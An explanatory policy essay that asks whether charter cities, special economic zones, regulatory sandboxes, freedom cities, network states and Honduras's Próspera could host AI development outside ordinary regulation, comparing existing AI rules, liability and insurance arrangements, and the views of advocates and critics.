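# Should charter cities and special economic zones host AI development free of ordinary regulation?

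## The kinds of exception, from supervised trials to self-governing zones

Governments have long set aside areas where some national rules do not apply. The most common kind is the special economic zone, which usually relaxes rules on tax, customs or permits. Over the past two decades, economists and entrepreneurs have also proposed new cities that would write much of their own law. Some technologists, investors and politicians now want to use such places to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology outside the usual rules. The proposals range from Próspera, a zone that already exists in Honduras, to "freedom cities", new US cities on federal land with lighter regulation. Supporters expect useful technology to arrive sooner. Critics answer that developers would be choosing their own regulator, beyond the control of voters, and that the zones would weaken the host state.

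A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by exempting it from rules that apply elsewhere. Regulatory arbitrage is moving an activity, or the company that runs it, to the place with the most convenient rules. Both terms presuppose a rule worth escaping, but much of the argument is imprecise about which rule that is. Many of the schemes on offer would exempt a developer from taxes, building permits or medical licensing and leave the rules on AI itself unchanged.

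### The ordinary rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, is the broadest law. It places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, according to the European Parliament's summary. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, so several states have written their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation,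 which California and New York leave optional.

The White House wants Congress to override the state laws. They stay in force until it does, according to *White House Publishes AI Legislative Framework to Preempt State AI Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. Federal oversight of the models themselves is mostly voluntary. An order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to models before release. But in the same month, the government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Under general liability law, a person injured by an AI product can also sue its maker for negligence or for selling a defective product, and fraud laws apply to AI companies as they do to any other.

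None of these rules requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model. A zone free of today's AI rules would therefore spare a frontier developer some disclosure, testing, and exposure to fines and lawsuits. That exemption has some value, and would have more if legislatures tightened the rules, but it is much narrower than "free of regulation" suggests.

Exceptions differ in which rules they lift, who writes the replacement and who can end the arrangement.

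| Exception | Rules it lifts | Who writes the replacement | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Specific rules, or only the fines for breaking them, for named firms | The regulator, in an agreement with the firm | The regulator, or the expiry date |
| Permitting relief on federal land | Parts of environmental review and building permits | Federal agencies | A later president for the order; the lease terms for a site |
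| Special economic zone | Usually tax, customs and permit rules | The national legislature | The national legislature |
| Charter city | Much of commercial and regulatory law | The city's own authorities, under a charter | The host state, within whatever limits the charter or a treaty sets |
| Network state | None, until a state recognises it | The community, by contract among its members | Each country where it owns land |

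### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator relaxes or waives rules for named firms, for a limited time and under supervision. Support for sandboxes is the mainstream position. EU law requires every member state to have one, Utah has run one since 2024, and the White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 call for them.

The European version, set out in Article 57 of the AI Act, protects firms from fines but leaves their legal duties in place. The firm agrees a plan with a national authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the Act during the trial. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them took part in the supervision. Civil liability remains, so anyone the experiment harms can claim damages in the usual way. The authority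 can also suspend the trial, permanently if necessary, when it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. The firm receives a report that it can later use as evidence of compliance.

Few firms have had the chance to use a national AI sandbox. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which draws on the European Parliament's research service, counted one working national sandbox as of August 2025, in Spain. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Spanish sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems, which is too few to show whether sandboxes make AI safer or bring it to market faster.

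Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also delayed the high-risk duties, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm with a stand-alone high-risk system will have four months to practise there before the duties apply. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, run a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission had proposed starting that sandbox in 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

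Utah does lift rules for individual companies. A state law of March 2024 created an Office of AI Policy that can temporarily waive specific laws for a company through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes the agreement with Doctronic, whose AI tool handles prescription refill requests. Utah normally requires a doctor to issue prescriptions. For one year the state will not enforce its professional licensing rules against Doctronic, so the tool can renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. The agreement waives no other laws, so those on health data and cybersecurity apply in full.

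So Utah has lifted a medical rule, not an AI rule. The essay reports no outcomes, such as error rates or the number of patients served, and treats the data as still to come.

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an office negotiating waivers with one company at a time may favour some companies over others, and that each waiver takes too much paperwork for the approach to cover a whole industry. It proposes instead that any system that reaches a set benchmark should qualify for a waiver, whoever made it. It also suggests that special economic zones or freedom cities could grant exemptions at scale by waiving many old rules for everyone inside a boundary, though it concedes that this invites regulatory arbitrage and a race to the bottom.

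Defenders of sandboxes can reply that a sandbox does not need to scale. The Foundation itself accepts company-by-company waivers as a reasonable way to pilot an application and collect data. Negotiating each agreement is also how the office supervises the trial: it knows what it has allowed, can hold the list to 192 drugs, and can decline to renew after a year. If the trial goes well, the legislature can change the law for everybody, so that companies no longer need waivers.

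The benchmark idea looks strongest for tasks like prescription refills, where reviewers can compare the tool's decisions with doctors' decisions. It looks much weaker for frontier models, because a benchmark needs an agreed test. CSIS found that governments still disagree about what counts as a catastrophic risk and whether outsiders should evaluate the models.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a much bolder federal version, the SANDBOX Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, AI companies could apply for waivers or modifications of federal rules to test products or offer them temporarily. Each waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed up to a total of ten years. Applicants would have to explain the benefits, list the foreseeable risks and say how they would reduce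 them. Companies granted a waiver would have to disclose it publicly and report any harm within 72 hours.

The dispute is over who decides whether to grant a waiver. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme, while the agencies that wrote the rules would consider the requests. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if an agency did not act within 90 days, and that the White House office could overrule an agency that said no. Cruz answers that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to obey the law. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, points to the reports that the White House office would have to send Congress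 on which waivers it had granted and how well they had worked. Those reports would give Congress a way to turn a good trial into general law, which answers the scaling objection. But they do little about automatic approval, which would let a waiver run for up to a decade because an agency missed a deadline, without the scrutiny expected of a supervised trial.

The bill would also do less for frontier AI than its name suggests. It covers only federal rules, so California's and New York's duties on model developers would still apply, and there are almost no federal rules on frontier models to waive. The companies most likely to benefit are those that put AI into fields federal agencies already regulate, such as medicine, finance and aviation.

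In May 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2750*, still listed the bill's last action as its referral to Cruz's own committee on 10 September 2025. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) treats it as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI, and that movement has other ways to pursue its goal.

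### Data centres on federal land

One of them is already rolling, and it concerns buildings. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked an order on AI infrastructure that President Biden had signed six months earlier. It covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, along with the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. Most of the text is about getting such projects through review faster:

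- Agencies are to find or create "categorical exclusions", classes of project that skip a full environmental review.
- Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not, by presumption, trigger a review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency is to modify its rules on air, water and toxic substances where they affect these projects.
- Wildlife agencies are to consult once on ten years of common construction work instead of site by site.

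The order also directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department to lease out suitable parts of military bases. It does not cover how developers test, document or release models. Unlike a zone, it is not limited to a defined area, because the environmental agency's part also applies to private land.

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it picked four to open to private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It later added Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The Portsmouth project became the largest of all and has since gradually moved off federal land.

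SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth in March 2026. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028, as Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. But the permit applications listed about 1,000 acres of private land nearby. SB Energy's filing with the US securities regulator confirmed that most of the 17 buildings will stand outside the department's property, according to Salley (2026) in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*. The county also has a say in the project, and its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet on 18 November, hours after the parties had finalised it, as Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.

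The other sites are at earlier stages:

- **Paducah.** The department chose the investment firm Brookfield and the power company NextEra in July 2026 for a 1.8-gigawatt campus costing more than $100 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date and notes that Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) adds that the clean-up of the old plant will run until 2065.
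- **Savannah River.** The contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) spells out that this is not a final award.
- **Oak Ridge.** The department invited proposals, received some, and turned them down for now to concentrate on completing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026.
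- **Army bases.** In November 2026 the Army offered 25-year leases at nine bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It will reject any plan for a data centre that does not bring its own power plant, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

The earliest opening date in these plans is 2028. A model trained at one of these sites will face the same AI rules as a model trained anywhere else in the country, because the California and New York laws apply to the developer regardless of where the chips are.

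The administration does want to lift state rules on AI development, but it has asked Congress to do so nationwide. According to Freshfields' summary, the same proposal would leave states in charge of zoning and of where AI infrastructure goes. The administration is therefore relying on federal land to deal with permits and on pre-emption to deal with state AI rules.

### Special economic zones, charter cities and network states

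In a special economic zone, any firm that sets up inside the boundary gets regulatory relief without negotiating for it. This answers the scaling objection but also removes case-by-case supervision. The national legislature writes the zone's terms and can repeal them, and national courts usually keep their authority. The first example enthusiasts cite is Shenzhen in China, which has been a zone since 1980.

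Conventional zones offer relief from customs duty or tax but leave safety laws in force, so they exempt AI development from AI rules only if their founding statutes lift those rules by name. Some zones go further. A few financial centres in the Gulf, for example, have their own commercial law and courts. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that, by agreement, is governed by the law of another. The host gives up some of its own rules there, and the foreign state's rules replace them.

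A charter city is a new city with wide power to write its own commercial and regulatory law under a founding charter. The economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in 2009 as a way to reduce poverty. He was trying to solve a problem of credibility. A poor country with bad institutions can announce excellent rules for a new city, but investors and migrants know that the next government may repeal them.

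Romer proposed dividing the work between countries. The host supplies empty land, and a second country with trusted institutions guarantees the charter, much as Britain's administration underwrote the law of Hong Kong. Because the land starts out empty, the only residents are people who chose to live under the charter. In one of his examples, Canada would run a city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba.

Unlike most projects now called charter cities, this plan includes a guarantor. A host that broke the charter would be breaking a commitment to another state, and the officials who enforced the rules would answer to an elected government, though a foreign one. Critics called this foreign control colonialism, which is a fair worry because residents could leave but could not vote out the people in charge.

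Without a guarantor state, a charter city needs some other way to make the host's promise credible. The Honduran form of charter city, the Zone for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDE), dates from 2013 and has no guarantor. Próspera is one of these zones.

A network state, Balaji Srinivasan's term, starts with people instead of land. It is an online community that buys land in many places and seeks diplomatic recognition. Its members can bind one another by contract, as members of any club can. But until a government grants recognition, every plot they buy remains under the law of the country where it lies, including its AI rules.

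## The case for havens and the people who make it

Advocates of havens disagree about where to build them but share an argument. They say that legislators wrote today's rules for older technologies, that these rules now block better technologies, and that national governments rarely repeal them. A small zone, they argue, can try different rules on people who chose to move there. They expect other places to copy the rules that work, and the damage from those that fail to stay inside a few square miles.

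The argument works best for medicine. Officials grow more cautious over time because they will face a hearing if they approve a harmful drug, but nobody confronts them for delaying a good one, since the patients it would have saved don't know who they are. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a milder version of the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 10/27/25* (2025). He argues that many changes most people want never happen, even where nobody strongly objects, because the system has become too complex and rigid to permit them.

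The claim about old rules mostly doesn't carry over to AI. A new drug takes 8 to 15 years and up to $2.6 billion to develop, and an advanced reactor design can spend more than ten years in review, according to Lutter's *Freedom Cities*, a February 2025 paper from the Charter Cities Institute, the nonprofit he runs. Frontier AI faces no such delay, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. But the claim does hold for AI products in fields with older rules, as Doctronic found with medical licensing in Utah.

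The claim about national politics looks weaker still. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect, and the White House is asking Congress to override state AI laws. AI developers seem to get relief through ordinary politics much faster than drug companies or reactor builders do. An advocate could answer that now is the time to set up a haven, before AI rules become as entrenched as drug rules. That's reasonable, but it justifies the haven only as protection against future rules.

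Medicine and AI differ most on consent. A patient who flies to a zone for an unapproved therapy bears most of the risk personally, and so does someone who rents a flat built under a looser code. But people anywhere can use a model trained in a zone, and if a criminal uses it for a cyberattack, the victims may never have heard of the zone. Even a new city can struggle to ensure that all its residents are volunteers. The founder of Sherbro Island City in Sierra Leone calls his site "greenfield", but the island has a town of about 10,000 people, and Alexander could not establish whether it is inside the zone.

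Enthusiasts who expect governments to copy successful zones can cite Shenzhen, whose methods China extended to other cities. But Alexander's account of Grand Bahama shows that success can provoke the host government instead of persuading it. The British colonial government handed Grand Bahama to an American financier under a charter in 1955. The zone's population grew from about 500 to 15,000 in twenty years, and it became the most prosperous part of the Bahamas. Around 1970 the government, embarrassed by a private enclave as independence approached, stripped away some of the zone's rights.

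People elsewhere would also learn less from an AI zone than from a zone that allows a drug early. Researchers can compare patients who took the drug in the zone with patients elsewhere, but they can't make that kind of comparison when a developer trains a model in a zone and sells it worldwide.

### Governments as competitors

Much of the theory comes from Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. In 2008, with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, he co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities in international waters. His essay *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009) argues that libertarians waste their time trying to persuade voters.

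Friedman treats government as an industry with two defects. Few new firms enter it, because starting one takes a war, a revolution or an election victory. Customers put up with a lot, because they can switch only by leaving their homes, jobs and friends. Any industry like that would sell a bad product. Settling the ocean would reduce both problems. People could start a settlement there without overthrowing anyone, and a dissatisfied household could tow its house to a different one, so governments would have to compete for residents.

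Economists have a more formal version of this argument. Charles Tiebout showed in 1956 that if people can move freely among many towns, they will sort themselves into the towns that offer the services they want. He assumed, among other things, that nothing a town does affects its neighbours.

Because of that assumption, Friedman's theory supports competing cities much better than it supports competing AI regulators. Competition rewards a government for pleasing whoever might leave. In an ordinary city those are the residents, who also have to live with the results of a bad building code. In an AI haven they are the developers, while most of the people a model could hurt live somewhere else and can't put pressure on the zone by leaving. Competition would then push the zone towards rules that developers like, whether or not those rules are good. Some developers would avoid a zone known for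 carelessness to protect their reputations with their own customers, but that pressure comes from outside the zone.

Seasteading never got far. French Polynesia signed a memorandum with the Institute in January 2017 but let it lapse the next year after local opposition. Friedman then turned to building on land. In 2019 he launched Pronomos Capital, a venture fund for companies that build new cities, with Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan among its backers. These companies buy cheap land, negotiate better rules with the host government, and profit if those rules attract residents and raise the value of the land. Pronomos has invested in Próspera and in Praxis, a proposed city that so far consists mostly of plans.

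Friedman would say that this gives founders a discipline governments lack, because founders earn nothing if nobody comes. It also makes the host's legal concessions the main source of profit, so founders have a strong incentive to ask for as many as possible.

Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist who supports such projects, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths AI would have prevented, had nobody held it back, are a form of murder. He applies the argument about delayed drugs to a whole technology. That argument supports lighter rules everywhere, not just in zones.

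### Srinivasan's seven steps

Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, starts from the same preference for leaving over voting. In a 2013 talk, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, he borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which means trying to change an institution from within, and "exit". His book *The Network State* (2022) turns exit into a procedure:

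1. Found a "startup society", an online community with a shared moral aim.
2. Organise it so that the members can act together.
3. Build trust through meetings in person, and an internal economy in cryptocurrency.
4. Raise money from members to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns.
5. Link those places online into a "network archipelago", which members enter with a digital passport.
6. Publish a running census on a blockchain that shows the community's population, income and property.
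7. Win diplomatic recognition from at least one existing state.

In Srinivasan's examples, not every community needs the last step. One that wants to live without sugar needs only a shared kitchen and some buildings, but a "post-FDA society", whose members could take medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, needs a government's permission. He expects some small country to make a deal once the census shows that the community's population and budget are comparable to a small country's. He points to Tuvalu, which earns money from its .tv internet domain, and El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender. Neither government gave an outside community the power to make law, so these are weak precedents for recognition.

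AI is a minor topic in the book, and the FDA is its main example of a regulator worth escaping. In later posts, Srinivasan has predicted that many strong AIs will keep one another in check, with no single system dominating. If he is right, frontier developers need less close supervision, but a scattering of small jurisdictions would be badly placed to respond if he is wrong.

He has tried the procedure himself with the Network School, which opened in September 2024 in a hotel at Forest City, a largely empty development in Malaysia close to Singapore. Residents pay a monthly fee for a room, meals, a gym, classes and a community. The school is an early version of the fourth step, and it is still subject to Malaysian law.

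### Freedom cities

The American version began in March 2023, when Donald Trump released a campaign video proposing a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. He talked about housing, factories and flying cars. Lutter's paper turned this into a legislative programme. Congress would let the heads of federal agencies waive or speed up particular rules inside the new cities, and a White House task force would choose the sites and give final approval. Private landowners could opt in, and existing towns could vote to join.

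| Field | What Lutter wants waived, speeded up or cut | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local zoning; permits within 60 days | Nowhere |
| Medicine | Early trials one to two years shorter; no repeat of trials already done for European or Japanese regulators | AI-designed drugs and AI diagnostics are among the products |
| Drones | Approval for flights beyond the pilot's sight in under three months instead of twelve | Nowhere |
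| Energy | Reactor reviews of 12 to 18 months; single permits for geothermal and hydrogen | Cheap power for data centres |
| Infrastructure | Federal environmental review | Nowhere |
| Government hiring | Some civil-rights directives and degree requirements | Nowhere |
| Tax | A 30% research credit; larger write-offs; lower income tax for specialists | AI is one of four fields that get the credit |

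None of the waivers concerns a rule on AI. Lutter pictures AI labs at the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco, but he mostly offers them faster construction. A developer there would get a tax credit, electricity and a building.

The plan also keeps far more power in Washington than a charter city would. Federal officials would decide which rules to waive, so in that respect a freedom city looks like a very large regulatory sandbox. Some activities on the list would also affect areas outside the boundary. Lutter wants test zones for cloud seeding, for instance, and seeded clouds can drift out of them.

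He forecasts $94 billion to $99 billion of investment in ten cities over four years. Housing accounts for $50 billion of it, and he gives no separate figure for data centres. His total of 768,000 to 783,000 jobs is too high even on his own assumptions, because he adds indirect jobs to construction and energy figures that he says already include them.

The lobbying followed the same priorities. WIRED reported in March 2025, in *"Startup City" Groups Say They're Meeting Trump Officials*, that several groups were drafting a bill for Congress. They wanted places where companies could run anti-ageing trials, start nuclear reactors and put up buildings without prior approval from the FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency. Trey Goff, Próspera's chief of staff, was one of the lobbyists. The account of meetings with Trump officials came from the groups themselves,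 which had an interest in seeming well connected.

Not much seems to have come of it. In October 2025 Astral Codex Ten described the administration as still working on the plan behind the scenes, though there was little firm information. The new suggestions were Belle Isle (an island park in Detroit) and some kind of partnership with Próspera's parent company. No statute appears to have followed by late 2026. Meanwhile the government has used the data-centre programme to offer AI companies federal land and faster permits without founding a city. Those were probably what the companies wanted most from a freedom city.

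### What became of Praxis

Praxis shows how far an ambitious plan can shrink when its founders deal with a real government. The company and online community, based in New York, billed itself in 2024 as the world's first network state. The Block's *'Network State' project Praxis secures $525 million to build crypto-friendly city* quotes a statement that its planned city would "foster breakthroughs in AI, crypto, biotech, energy, and advanced manufacturing". According to Diario de Yucatán's *Quieren construir en Uruguay una ciudad del futuro* (2026), the founders looked around the Mediterranean but judged it too close to active conflicts, and they met public opposition when they considered buying Greenland.

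In September 2026 Praxis settled on Uruguay. It had signed an agreement with +Colonia, a development already under construction on the coast near Colonia del Sacramento. Emma Bubola first reported this in The New York Times on 22 September, in an article that also appeared in Portuguese as *Tecno-utopistas querem construir uma cidade para o mundo pós-IA* (Bubola, 2026). The agreement is largely non-binding, according to *نخبة تكنولوجية تبني "مدينة آمنة" من "اضطرابات" الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), in which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan retells the Times report at length. Praxis is due to start buying land in Uruguay by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Dryden Brown, plans to move in December 2026, and the first members would follow in 2027, into buildings that +Colonia is putting up anyway.

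The legal ambition has shrunk the most. Brown used to describe Praxis as a "crypto state" that needed a special legal and regulatory environment. He now says it will operate under existing Uruguayan law and is not seeking its own governance for the time being, according to a Taiwanese commentary, 張 (2026), *科技烏托邦主義者 為後AI時代打造新城*. An AI company that moved to +Colonia would therefore face the same rules as one in Montevideo.

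The qualifier "for the time being" may matter, because Praxis' website, *Neostate*, still refers to "building toward an autonomous nation". Silvia Nane, who co-chairs the programme committee of Uruguay's governing Frente Amplio, said the state would have to act if the project sought legal autonomy, according to la diaria's *Silvia Nane sobre proyectos “tecnolibertarios” en +Colonia* (2026). In *Proyecto Praxis abre interrogantes sobre soberanía, privilegios y desarrollo tecnológico en Uruguay*, Barrios (2026) interviewed specialists who doubted that the country would gain much and asked for more information about how the project would work.

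Most of the money Praxis has announced is conditional. It had raised nearly $20 million by 2023, some of it from Sam Altman's venture firm Apollo Projects, according to Il Post's *Il progetto per costruire una città futuristica per ricchi stranieri in Uruguay* (2026). In 2024 it announced $525 million, of which $500 million was a facility from GEM Digital, a cryptocurrency investment firm. To draw on the facility, Praxis has to issue tokens that represent rights to future property and list them on a public exchange. ForkLog reported at the time that GEM then releases the money in stages as Praxis obtains permits, buys land, starts building and fills the city with residents.

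Accounts differ on how much of the money came without those conditions. 張 puts the upfront commitment at $25 million, as part of the $500 million. ForkLog reports that another lender, Arch Lending, is providing a separate $25 million on top of GEM's facility, which fits the announced total better. In both accounts, at least $475 million depends on investors buying a token whose value depends on the city the money is supposed to build.

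Other numbers are no more certain. Praxis claims more than 150,000 members. Al Bayan reported that about 2,500 of them had promised to move, while Il Post found a figure of 4,500 on the company's website a few days later. Pérez (2026), in *“Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales”*, writes that it is unclear how many members really exist, and that the $1 billion announced for Uruguay is a projection and nobody has committed the money. She adds that Thiel declined to invest directly because he doubted that Praxis could carry out the project.

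AI's role in the plan has also changed. The 2024 statement promised a city where people would develop AI. The website now offers things that need no exemption from AI rules: "luxury residences and resorts", to be enjoyed partly on the proceeds of AI, and software that introduces members to one another.

### Buterin's dissent

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, likes much of this movement but disagrees with it about AI. In a 2022 review of Srinivasan's book, he welcomed the idea of new communities with their own norms, but objected to the power it gives founders and worried that network states would serve only the wealthy.

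He then tried a smaller experiment called Zuzalu, a temporary town at a resort on the coast of Montenegro where about 200 people lived together from 25 March to 25 May 2023. Buterin wanted something larger than a shared house and longer than a conference, so that people working on longevity, cryptography, AI and new forms of governance would have time to form habits and friendships. Others have since organised many similar gatherings, and he returned to the subject in *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom* (2025). Zuzalu had no charter and made no laws, which suggests that people can get much of what they want from a network state, mainly the company of others who share their interests, by leasing a site under ordinary law.

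Later in 2023, Buterin responded to Andreessen's manifesto and to effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible. In *My Techno-Optimism*, he agreed that delay usually does more harm than people notice. But he made an exception for AI because a mind more capable than ours could permanently end human control. His alternative, d/acc, favours speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without concentrating power, such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for checking information. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic.

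A d/acc zone could approve vaccines quickly, for example, and most of the usual argument for havens would apply to it. But Buterin's proposals for frontier AI are close to the opposite of a haven. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (January 2025), he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could keep one data centre running without keeping them all running, regardless of its location or the local law.

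## Próspera in Honduras: who makes the rules and who can end them

Próspera is much further along than Praxis or the Network School. It has land, a governing council, a legal code and an arbitration centre on Roatán, a Honduran island in the Caribbean, and more land near the mainland port of La Ceiba. It has also spent more than four years fighting the Honduran state over its right to exist.

Próspera ZEDE is, or was, a local government under Honduran law. Honduras Próspera Inc. is the Delaware company that organised the zone, supplied its first land and runs its services under contract. The company planned to earn fees for governing and profits from developing land, according to its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), its main filing against Honduras. An official called the Technical Secretary makes decisions, a nine-member council reviews them, and a national committee, CAMP, had to approve new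 rules. Próspera says that the Honduran constitution, treaties and criminal law still apply inside the zone, but that the zone can write its own commercial, labour, environmental and industrial rules.

### Choosing a regulator

Próspera's most unusual procedure is the regulatory election, in which a firm in a listed industry chooses the rules it will follow. Frazee, in *Regulated Industries*, a page on Próspera's help site, lists ten such industries: agriculture, construction, food, finance and insurance, health, energy, manufacturing, mining, waste management and private security. A firm in one of them has three options:

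1. Adopt the industry's rules from Honduras or one of 35 other countries, down to the level of a particular state and city.
2. Petition the council to adopt rules that the firm has written itself, or use rules that an earlier petitioner got through.
3. Make no choice and accept liability under common law, the judge-made law of negligence and contract. A firm that wrongfully injures someone can then owe three times the damage. Its owners and managers can be personally liable too, up to the amount they invested or a year's pay, whichever is greater.

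Under the first option, a clinic could follow the rules of Houston, Texas, without ever having worked there. A Houston inspector couldn't give it a permit, so it would have to show "good faith" compliance another way. Frazee's *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries* suggests hiring a retired inspector to swear that the business would have passed. A firm doesn't have to pick the strictest country, so customers get the protection of whichever listed country suits the firm. The firm must disclose its choice in its contracts, so a careful customer can at least refuse.

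The second option has more conditions, which Frazee's *Petition for Optimal Regulation* lists. The firm must present the full text of its proposed rules at a public council meeting, word them so that competitors could use them too, and propose ways to check compliance and measure whether the rules work. It must also indemnify Próspera against any liability for approving them. While the council considers the petition, the firm can operate under its own draft, and it is safe from triple damages as long as it follows that draft in good faith. This temporary protection under rules that nobody else has approved looks like the weakest point in the design.

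Insurers do much of the compliance checking. Every firm in a listed industry must hold "regulatory insurance", with exceptions for small food, farming and construction businesses. At first the insurer can inspect almost anything and suspend operations at its discretion. Within six months its auditor recommends permanent standards for the firm. After that, the firm pays an expert it chooses to certify compliance, usually every quarter, and the auditor makes random checks about twice a year. An expert who certifies fraudulently is personally liable for triple damages, and a firm that loses its policy can no longer operate legally in the zone.

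Próspera has a good deal of inspection despite its reputation for having no rules. But the insurer of last resort, Próspera Insurance Company, is an affiliate of the zone's service provider, and Honduras Próspera makes more money when more businesses come. Outside insurers may compete with the affiliate.

### An AI developer in the zone

Software and AI are not on the list of industries. A lab that moved to Próspera to train a frontier model would not have to make an election or file a petition. It would owe a general duty of reasonable care and have to obey Honduran criminal law and the zone's statutes on labour, coral reefs and hazards. Under the hazard statute, anyone who runs a hazardous activity outside recognised standards pays for any damage it causes, even if they were careful. An arbitrator would have to decide whether training a powerful model counts as hazardous.

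The amount of insurance the lab needs depends on its residency and its other activities. Frazee's *Regulatory Insurance Explained* gives the figures. The insurer of last resort can reduce the minimums.

| What the developer does in the zone | Rules it follows | Minimum cover | Highest yearly premium from the insurer of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains models as an e-resident company | Common law | None | None |
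| Trains models as a full-time resident company | Common law | $20,000 | $260 |
| Practises medicine with AI | An election in the health industry | $500,000 | $7,080 |
| Makes chips or runs a power plant | An election in manufacturing or energy | $500,000 | $14,160 |

A data centre's power plant would therefore need 25 times as much cover as the lab training a model inside the data centre.

Suppose the lab raised $50 million from shareholders and has $30 million left. Criminals use its model to do $200 million of damage, and the victims prove that the lab was negligent. The insurer pays at most $20,000, and the lab can pay $30 million before it goes bankrupt.

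Próspera's guidance is inconsistent on whether triple damages apply to firms outside the ten industries. If they do, the victims can claim $600 million and pursue the shareholders for up to the $50 million they invested. The victims would recover about $80 million, plus a little from managers' salaries, and bear the remaining $120 million of their losses. Tripling the damages wouldn't reduce that shortfall, because nobody with money would be left to pay. If triple damages don't apply, the victims get about $30 million. The policy also covers only awards from Próspera's own arbitration centre, so victims who sued in their home courts wouldn't get even the $20,000.

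Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". It can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that. An insurer that had to pay for the disaster would have a reason to inspect the company, charge it more for carelessness, or refuse to cover it. But an insured company also has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect outweighs the second.

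Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI safer, above all by guarding against catastrophes, but probably won't unless governments intervene. Trout proposes requiring catastrophic-risk cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the AI companies own jointly, and banning "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so has an interest in the answer. Trout also cites sceptics, who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

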